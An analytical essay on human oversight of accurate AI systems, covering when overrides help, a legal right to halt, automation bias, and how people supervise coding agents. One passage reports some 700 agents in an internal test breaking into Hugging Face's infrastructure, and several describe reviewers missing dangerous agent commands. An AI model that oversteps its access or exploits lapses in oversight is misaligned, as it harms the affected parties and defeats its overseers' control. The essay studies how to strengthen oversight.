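# Accurate AI systems, human oversight and the right to halt

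## What accuracy, human oversight and a right to halt mean

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can watch the system, understand its output and intervene. Lawmakers rely on it where software helps make important decisions about people, such as those on welfare payments, credit, hiring and medical diagnosis. Oversight makes sense when the person is the better judge, but some systems now err less often than their supervisors, so each intervention risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one. A right to halt is narrower than oversight. It is the legal authority to stop a whole system, together with protection from being penalized for doing so.

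Suppose a welfare agency buys a program that grants or refuses 10,000 benefit claims a month and gets 1% of them wrong. The company that builds and supplies the program is the provider. The agency, which uses the program in its own work, is the deployer. The officer the agency assigns to supervise the program is the overseer.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct by a stated standard. The benefits program is 99% accurate, so it makes 9,900 right decisions a month and 100 wrong ones. If the agency's caseworkers used to get 4% wrong, 300 fewer claimants a month now get a wrong decision. "Accurate system" is a plainer name for a "high-fidelity system", which is one whose outputs match the correct answer or the intended task at a very high rate.

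However, someone had to decide which answers were correct. Suppose the agency scored the program against the verdicts of a senior panel, and the panel misread the rules in 300 of the 10,000 cases. The program disagreed with the panel in 100 cases, so its published error rate is 1%. If the program was right in all 100, it still shared the panel's mistake in 200 others. If it was wrong in all 100, it shared all 300 of the panel's mistakes and made 400 in total. The true error rate is therefore between 2% and 4%.

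A real dispute of this kind arose in 2020, when Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, adjusted students' grades with an algorithm based on their schools' past results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Those grades were errors if the teachers' predictions count as the correct answers, but the algorithm may have done quite well if accuracy means consistency with past results.

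An accuracy figure also does not measure how serious the errors are. In 10,000 decisions, a hundred overpayments of ten pounds and a hundred wrongful refusals to people with no other income both give an error rate of 1%.

The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors are clustered. The 100 mistakes may affect unrelated claimants for unrelated reasons, or they may all affect people paid weekly because an update misreads weekly payslips. If exactly 100 such people claim that month, the program is wrong about every one of them and still 99% accurate. Annual averages can hide clusters too. At about 500 decisions a working day, a program that got every decision wrong for two and a half days and made no other mistakes would still be about 99% accurate for the year.

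Scattered errors call for someone to review individual cases, but a cluster of errors may call for someone who can stop the program. *The red flag for AI?*, a commentator's essay, argues that testing, live monitoring and circuit breakers control an error repeated at scale better than a person checking each decision. That seems right for the weekly payslips, because an officer who corrects those claims one at a time has 100 to correct this month and will have another 100 next month.

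### Approving, overriding and halting

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person in monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. Intervention can take very different forms.

The agency might require its officer to approve every decision before it takes effect. At five minutes a claim, that takes about 833 hours a month, so she will need four or five colleagues. The agency might instead let decisions take effect by default while she monitors them and overrides some. Overriding means replacing or disregarding one output while the system keeps running. Or the agency might let her halt the program, which stops the whole operation, so no claim gets a decision from it, right or wrong, until it restarts.

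Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a good way to tell required approval from other forms of oversight, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the officer must approve, the claim stays undecided until she does, and they call her position a gate. If she may only intervene, the decision goes out without her, and they call her position a switch. A seemingly small change of procedure can turn a gate into a switch, as when a computer that used to wait for a person's approval now acts unless someone vetoes within a minute.

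A mandatory signature counts as a gate on this test, however routine it has become. That is causally correct, but it shows that a person's causal position guarantees little. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined result gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight. The officer may sign out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and the EDPS regards a process that relies on such signatures as automated in effect. Baum and Laux likewise hold that a person in the right causal position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

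A person can intervene by overriding an AI system's output or by halting the system. Baum and Laux's definition allows for either, since the person may change an output or the decision process itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also lists them as separate interventions. The same person need not do both. In the paper's example, a radiologist overrides particular diagnoses and reports the pattern of errors to people at another level of oversight.

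Overrides and halts also need different evidence. An override rests on a belief about one claim, such as that this woman is entitled to the money, whereas a halt rests on a belief that the program's decisions from now on will do more harm than waiting would. An officer who is worse than the program at judging claims can still be right that it has broken down. For example, the officer does not need to be good at benefits law to notice that the program has refused every claim since nine o'clock. A halt can also still be possible when it is too late for an override. An auditor who reads the logs on Friday cannot override a refusal in time if it reached the claimant on Tuesday, but she can halt the next Monday's run.

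### Why "strict oversight" can mean any of these

The usual terms for human oversight don't help much, because sources use them differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, a human on the loop, who monitors and handles exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) keeps the first two names but adds a "human in command", who has the final say over the system, which is a different job from reviewing aggregate performance. Manheim and Homewood instead distinguish control, which is operational and acts before or during use to prevent failures, from oversight, which works after the fact or at the level of policy and governance. By their definitions, an officer who stops a running program is exercising control, and a law that required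 only "oversight" might not cover her.

Laws and guidance vary in the same way. An essay in Harvard JOLT, a law and technology journal, compares the EU AI Act with a California proposal. The Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to stop them, while the proposal would require a person to approve an AI system's actions in critical infrastructure before it carries them out. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for more formalised, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, but does not by itself specify whether an agency should hire more approvers, train better supervisors or install a better way to stop the system.

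Two agencies could both claim strict oversight of the same benefits program. One has six people sign every decision, but none of them can stop the program. The other approves nothing in advance but has an officer with the authority to shut the program down. Staff at the first agency handle all 10,000 decisions, including the 9,900 that were already right, so they could introduce errors into any of them. Oversight at the second agency affects no decisions until the officer halts the program, and then it affects all of them. The argument that oversight reduces accuracy may be sound against the first agency and irrelevant to the second. The first model may not be available for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks through tools and accounts with little supervision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers approval of each action in a long task impossible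 by construction.

### What makes a halt a right

A night cleaner who can reach the server's plug is technically able to halt the benefits program but has no right to. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), distinguishes the technical ability to interrupt a system from the authority to do so. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Among incidents where a stop was feasible but nobody made one, those involving informational, economic or social harm mostly lacked someone with clear legal authority to use the practical means available, while those involving physical harm or autonomous systems mostly lacked the means itself. Language models' judgments about what might have stopped an incident call for some caution, but a benefits program looks like a case where providing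 a means to halt is easier than settling who may use it.

Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, saw that lawyers use the word "right" for four different legal positions. His distinctions make it easier to state what the cleaner lacks. As Herstein (2023) explains them in *Legal Rights*, I have a claim against you if you owe me a duty. I have a privilege if I owe you no duty to refrain from what I want to do. I have a power if I can change your legal position by my own act, and an immunity if you cannot change mine. Most legal rights combine several of these positions.

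The core of a right to halt is the power to change what the agency is obliged to do. The agency is free to keep the program running until the officer declares a halt. It then has a duty to stop the program, even if its managers think she is mistaken. Her declaration creates this duty much as accepting an offer creates a contract. She need not switch the program off herself, because the agency's engineers can do that and her declaration obliges them to.

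A legal power alone may do its holder little good. Herstein mentions an old rule about open markets under which a thief could apparently make a valid sale of stolen goods, but it would be odd to call that the thief's right. An officer whose contract forbids her to halt without a manager's consent could be in a similar position if the law gave her the power to halt but didn't change her contract. Her halt would bind the agency, but the agency could then discipline her for it. She therefore also needs a privilege, so that she breaches no duty by halting, and protection against what the agency might do to her afterward.

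The protection can be an immunity or a claim. If the officer has an immunity, the agency has no legal power to penalise her, so a dismissal for halting the program has no legal effect and she still has her job. (Judges have an immunity of this sort from civil liability for what they do in court.) If she has a claim, the agency ought not to penalise her, but a dismissal still takes effect, and she can sue over it as a wrong. An officer who expects to win compensation two years after losing her salary may well decide to leave the program running. An immunity can also cover the power to halt itself, so that the agency cannot withdraw it when she is about to use it.

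A duty to halt differs from a right to halt because it leaves the officer no choice. Suppose the rules require her to halt the program whenever appeals overturn more than 5% of a week's refusals. That threshold is a trigger, the condition or evidence that must exist before a halt is allowed or required. She still has the power to halt, since her declaration still binds the agency, but whoever wrote the trigger has decided when she must use it. Herstein observes that we would not naturally speak of a judge's "right" to give the ruling she is bound to give. A duty may help if officers would otherwise hesitate, but it does not ensure that they will act. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach and go around, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report cited by Perez. A law can combine the two, with a duty to halt once the trigger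 is met and a right to halt in doubtful cases short of it.

### Needless and missed halts

Anyone with authority to halt a system can misuse it by stopping a system that is working properly (a needless halt) or by failing to stop one that isn't (a missed halt). If the officer needlessly halts the benefits program for a day, 500 people wait for decisions, 495 of which would have been correct. If an update pushes the error rate to 20% and she does nothing, the program makes 100 wrong decisions a day, instead of five, until somebody acts.

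Even a simple stop button can be left unused when it is needed or pressed when it is not. Perez describes the death of a man whom an escalator trapped at a Boston-area station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them. But an abrupt stop can make other riders fall, so Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear that pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. After the Boston death, the authority there ran a campaign telling riders to use the button, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case proves little about the campaign. But the Washington authority had accepted a greater risk of missed halts in order to have fewer needless ones, and any agency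 that writes a trigger for a halt makes a similar choice. If the officer may act on a faint suspicion, she will sometimes stop a working program, and if she must wait for proof, a faulty one will run for longer, so only better evidence can reduce both errors together.

AI agents made the matter urgent in 2026. In July, during an internal test at OpenAI, some 700 agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez points out that it relied on its own defences to do so, not on any law made for AI.

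There are two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. When does requiring a person to approve, override or stop an accurate system make its results worse? If somebody should have a right to halt the system, how should the law design that right: who holds it, whether the holder must give a reason, what protects her from penalty, how the system stops safely and restarts, and which legal instrument should contain the right?

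## When a human override makes decisions better or worse

Whether the benefits officer's overrides help on balance depends on how often she corrects a wrong decision, how often she overturns a right one, and how many decisions were wrong to begin with.

### The break-even condition

Let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its wrong decisions that she corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. As a share of all decisions, her review removes c × e errors and adds f × (1 − e). Review therefore reduces errors only if

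c × e > f × (1 − e)

Even a reviewer who seems fairly careful can add more errors than she removes. Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and she corrects 60% of the wrong decisions but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct ones. She removes 60 errors and adds 198 among the 9,900 correct decisions, so the total rises from 100 to 238. The total is the same whether she must approve every decision or may step in when she chooses, because only the decisions she changes affect it.

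If the officer corrects 60% of the program's errors, she breaks even when she wrongly overrides about 0.6% of its correct decisions, or about 60 of 9,900. If the program got 10% of claims wrong instead of 1%, she would break even at about 6.7%. With a mistaken override rate of 2%, she would then cut errors from 1,000 to 580.

| Program's error rate (e) | Break-even f when c is 60% | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong decision than a right one |
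|---|---|---|
| 27% | 22% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 6.7% | 9 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 999 |

The last column comes from rearranging the condition as c/f > (1 − e)/e, so it holds whatever share of errors she catches. A better program makes her task harder even if she is exactly as able as before. (She may also catch a smaller share of the errors, since attention declines when errors are rare.)

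An agency can check the condition without estimating all three numbers by taking a sample of the officer's overrides and having someone establish the correct decisions. If the only possible decisions are to grant or refuse, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. In the example, 60 of her 258 overrides are right, or 23%.

Suppose the officer decides every claim afresh and errs on 4% of them, as the old caseworkers did, and her mistakes are no more common on the claims the program got wrong. She then corrects 96 of the program's 100 errors but introduces 396 of her own, which leaves 400. A reviewer who is less accurate than the program can still help, but only if she overrides it selectively. If she does so only when she is nearly certain, and so corrects 20 errors and introduces five, the total falls from 100 to 85.

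### When one error is worse than another

The agency should weigh errors by the harm they do, rather than counting them all equally as the calculation has so far. Let a be the average harm that a correction prevents and b the average harm that a mistaken override does. Leaving aside the officer's time, review is worthwhile if c × e × a exceeds f × (1 − e) × b. In the example, she corrects 60 decisions and wrongly overrides 198 correct ones, so her review does more good than harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as those she adds.

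The agency can influence this by choosing which decisions she may override. Suppose the program refuses 3,000 of the 10,000 claims, 60 of them wrongly, and the officer may only turn refusals into payments. She corrects 36 wrongful refusals but also makes 59 overpayments, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 123. The agency should still want her review if it thinks a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as an overpayment.

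Someone has to choose the weights, and professionals already do so implicitly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) inferred radiologists' weights from the treatment or follow-up they recommended. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. If the agency thought an overpayment was half as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should let the officer review refusals but not all 10,000 claims.

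### What happens when people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation), but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23).

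Combining people and AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). The losses also came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a benefits officer does. Tasks such as writing showed a small gain that may have been due to chance.

One of the experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, so the participants raised the AI's errors from 27 per hundred to 31. On photographs of birds the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which cut the errors from 27 per hundred to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better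 at judging when to trust themselves, a hypothesis that would explain the opposite results. It is also worrying that people made the hotel review decisions worse, because with a 27% error rate they only had to be 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to match the AI's accuracy.

These averages cover very different experiments, and many of the tasks were artificial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 real bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk score produced a recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judge could override it for any reason. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

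When a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, it is hard to tell who was right, because nobody can observe whether he would have missed a court date or committed a new offence if released. The researchers therefore used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extrapolated from these judges' results to a release rate of 100% to estimate how all defendants below that score would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look inaccurate.

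On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. A new arrest is an imperfect measure of misconduct, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. The judges did have errors to correct, since the researchers estimated that about 14% of the defendants the algorithm recommended for release would miss court or face a new arrest.

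Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs using an online test, which rated each applicant green, yellow or red. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one, and the 445 managers in the data made about 22% of the exceptions open to them. Those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers were trading length of service for more productive workers.

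The hiring study is weaker evidence than the bail study. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. They also compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so an occasional exception may still do good. The result therefore supports limiting overrides more than it supports banning them.

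Whether an override improves a decision depends on the reviewer's incentives as well as skill. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the decision turns out badly. If that is right, c and f can change with a reviewer's incentives. An officer who expects trouble for departing from the program will override it less often, whether it is right or wrong.

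### Why a good prediction can make an expert worse

Agarwal and colleagues tested how an accurate algorithm's predictions affect radiologists' readings of chest X-rays. In principle, the predictions should never make a radiologist less accurate, because she can ignore them. The study involved 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists read the X-rays with or without the algorithm's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Judged against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists, the algorithm by itself was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

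The radiologists still did no better on average when they saw the algorithm's predictions, although their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the algorithm's. The predictions helped when the algorithm gave a condition a very low probability and hurt when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and then learns that the algorithm estimates a 40% chance of disease. Because this is above the average rate among patients, she treats it as a second sign of disease and becomes more confident that the patient is ill. But the estimate already reflects the shadow she saw.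 If a shadow like that usually leads to a higher estimate, 40% should make her less confident. Giving the algorithm too little weight would only have wasted some of its help, whereas counting the same evidence twice can move her judgment in the wrong direction.

### What good reviewers know

Angelova and colleagues found that the 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as other judges, and for defendants with similar records. The better judges apparently did so well because of how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant accused of a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, they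 became less willing to release other defendants. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows their release rate falling by as much as 12 percentage points.

The radiologists benefited from private information too. Clinical histories brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' standard, but the algorithm's predictions did not. The officer at the benefits agency could benefit in the same way. If she telephones a claimant and learns that the payslip on file belongs to his brother, she can correct an error using a fact the program didn't have, rather than relying on her judgment over the program's, with little risk of changing a right answer to a wrong one.

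Sometimes the agency should give the program the missing information and dispense with the officer. But clinical histories are hard to use for training an algorithm because of logistics and privacy law, and it is hard to prepare a benefits program for everything a claimant might say on the telephone. As long as such gaps remain, a person who can fill them has something to add.

Restricting overrides to good reviewers would be difficult because they are hard to identify. The better and worse bail judges had similar years of experience and similar politics, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones did. Among the radiologists, 48% improved on average with the algorithm's help, and neither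 experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Identifying good reviewers would be even harder with an accurate program, because they would see few errors. An officer who checks 1,000 claims will meet about ten wrong decisions, which is too few to tell whether she catches 40% of them or 70%.

### How far the older results carry over

Much of this evidence predates current AI systems. Hoffman and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2018. Angelova and colleagues published theirs in 2025, but its cases end in March 2020. The radiologists used an algorithm from 2019, and part of that experiment ran in the first five months of 2022, according to its registry entry, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). None of these studies tested doctors working with the language models of 2026, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions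 hold for generative AI.

The bail algorithm, the X-ray algorithm and the classifiers of birds and hotel reviews are also far less than 99% accurate. If people were no better than these participants at choosing which answers to override, they would do more harm with a 99% accurate system, because there would be more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. People might choose better with a system that can answer questions about its reasoning. But neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, so it would be rash to rely on this without a trial.

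### Reviewing only some cases

The agency could have the officer review only the decisions in which the program has the least confidence. Suppose the 500 lowest-confidence decisions contain 60 of the program's 100 errors. If the officer still corrects 60% of the errors she reviews and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions, she removes 36 errors and adds nine, so the total falls to 73. This takes her about 42 hours a month instead of 833. She is no more skilled than when she reviewed every claim and raised the total to 238, but the program is wrong on 12% of the claims she now sees, compared with 1% of all claims.

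More generally, if p is the chance that a particular decision is wrong, reviewing it reduces expected errors when p exceeds f/(c + f). For this officer the threshold is about 3.2%. It is lower for decisions where a mistake would be especially harmful, so it can make sense to review those even when the program is fairly sure of them. If wrongly refusing someone is ten times as bad as wrongly paying him, she should check any refusal with more than about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, leaving aside the time the check takes.

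Selective review requires confidence estimates that separate the decisions likely to be wrong from the rest, and an accuracy figure cannot show whether they do. If they do not, the 500 decisions will contain about five errors, and the officer will remove three and add ten. The estimates should also be calibrated, which means that about 5% of the decisions with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong. Otherwise the agency cannot tell which decisions lie above the 3.2% threshold. Calibration alone is not enough, because a program that was right 99% of the time and reported 99% confidence in every decision would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the agency choose what to review.

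The claims that are hard for the program may be hard for the officer too. If she wrongly overrides 10% of the correct decisions in the difficult pile, she adds 44 errors while removing 36, so the agency would make fewer errors without her review. In the radiology study, however, unaided radiologists did better than the algorithm when it was unsure. When it was confident that a condition was absent, it did better than the radiologists, whether or not they saw its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would give most cases either to the algorithm or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Under that policy, people would be involved in about half the cases if missing a disease was considered serious enough.

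So perhaps the officer should decide the uncertain claims without seeing the program's assessments. She would then improve the results if her error rate on those claims was below the program's 12%. This is still a calculation from experimental data, and the researchers caution that people may behave differently once they know they are getting only certain kinds of case. There is little direct evidence either way. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. These showed an average gain, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

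The largest trial here of a selective arrangement comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. The scores ran from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's Australian medical news report *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

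AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The headline 12% reduction in interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due, is less certain. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI support was not appreciably worse by this measure, but did not establish that it was better.

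A more basic limit of the trial as evidence on overrides is that at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and no group of women was screened by AI alone. Gommers and colleagues therefore show that a second human reading can be reserved for the riskiest images without losing accuracy, but not whether the first reading improves on the AI. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, so the trial also did not test the latest systems.

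Any scheme that uses a system's confidence to choose which decisions a person reviews will miss the errors the system makes confidently. After the update that misreads weekly payslips, for example, the program may assign high confidence to all 100 wrong decisions, and none of them would then reach the officer. The agency could also give her 200 claims chosen at random each month. About two of those will involve a weekly payslip, and if she recognises 60% of errors, there is roughly a 70% chance that she will notice at least one. Correcting that error helps one claimant, but the other 99 will be helped only if she reports the fault to someone who can fix or stop the program.

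## Why people supervising an accurate system miss its rare errors

In the calculations so far, the officer recognises 60% of the program's errors, however rare they become. In practice she would probably recognise fewer. As the program improves, she sees fewer errors and has less reason to look closely, so she gets used to agreeing and misses a larger share of the errors that remain. If she stops deciding claims herself, she may also lose some of the skill needed to spot them. There is strong evidence that rarity makes errors harder to catch, but the evidence on loss of skill is thin and conflicting.

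### Failing to see an error and declining to object

An officer can let an error through because she can't tell it from a correct decision, or because she has doubts and doesn't act on them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. In its simplest form, every claim arouses some degree of suspicion in her. Wrong decisions arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and she objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion, k, is the height of the threshold above the midpoint between them. If c is again the share of wrong decisions she corrects and f the share of correct ones she wrongly overrides, then

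d′ = z(c) − z(f)

k = −[z(c) + z(f)] / 2

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. An officer with c at 60% and f at 2% has a sensitivity of about 2.3 and a criterion of about 0.9.

Suppose she now catches only 20% of errors. If she has become more reluctant to object, she will also wrongly override fewer correct decisions, about 0.08%. If she still wrongly overrides 2% of them, her sensitivity has dropped to about 1.2, and telling her to object more often would mostly produce more mistakes. Or she may be reading one claim in three and approving the rest unread, in which case both rates fall by two-thirds. To tell which has happened, the agency needs to know how often she objects to correct decisions as well as how many errors she misses.

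Some reluctance to overrule an accurate program is sensible. To leave as few errors as possible, an officer should set her criterion at ln[(1 − e)/e]/d′, where e is the program's error rate and d′ is her sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 2.3, she would catch about 58% of the errors if the program is wrong 10% of the time, but only about 20% if it is wrong 1% of the time. In the second case, she would remove 20 errors from 10,000 decisions and add eight. If she caught 60% of the errors instead, she would add more than she removed. An agency that expects her to catch most of an accurate program's errors is therefore asking her to make its decisions less accurate overall. This may be worthwhile if the errors she misses are much worse than the ones she adds. If they are ten times as bad, she should catch about 56% of them.

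### What rarity does to detection

In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other experiments have found the same effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and images of skin lesions.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and US airport screeners. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists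 and 95% for baggage screeners, although some of those targets would be hard to find at any frequency.

People may miss rare errors partly out of habit. When nearly every answer is "nothing there", they start giving it sooner, sometimes before they have finished looking, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers also treat the effect as a change in criterion, meaning that people need more evidence before they report a target they hardly ever see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), examines this change.

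In the older vigilance research, people watched for brief signals, such as a blip on a screen. An engineer watching a live dashboard for a sudden fault is doing something close to that. The benefits officer's task is closer to reading a mammogram, because the claim stays on her screen until she moves on. But checking a benefits decision isn't a visual search, so the fourfold increase in misses may not apply to it.

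### The pull of the machine's answer

Unlike the people in these search experiments, an overseer sees a machine's answer, and automation bias can make her more likely to accept it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, so an explanation can make an error more persuasive.

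People do not always defer, and the radiologists and bail judges described earlier often discounted an algorithm's advice. A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence of automation bias. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed 95% of its recommendations. If the system was right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would have agreed with it just as often. Finding out whether people are checking requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

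### How people supervise coding agents

Many AI agents that write software ask a person's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when the tester had already answered 50 or more requests.

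Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline within sessions comes from comparing different people. Because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, we can't tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or didn't read the request. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands whose danger was meant to be obvious.

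Reports from ordinary use suggest that some users don't review an agent's actions and others are shown too little to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and missing or inadequate user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports involved both. A user who has turned the requests off might catch errors by looking, but looking more carefully doesn't help a user who sees only the name of a script. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what an agent had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper warns that repeated approval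 may not mean growing trust. Few developers check afterwards either, since only 20% of those in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions.

Agreement may become a habit over months as well as hours. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

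Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but better code would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments. They had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. The best evidence for habituation is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, which makes improvement in the agents a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

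Some experienced users may be changing how they supervise rather than giving up. The Decoder reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They were relying less on approving actions beforehand and more on stopping the agent when needed. That could be a better use of their attention if they notice when to interrupt, which these figures do not measure.

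### Whether skill fades

An officer who no longer decides claims may gradually forget how. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspected growths. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

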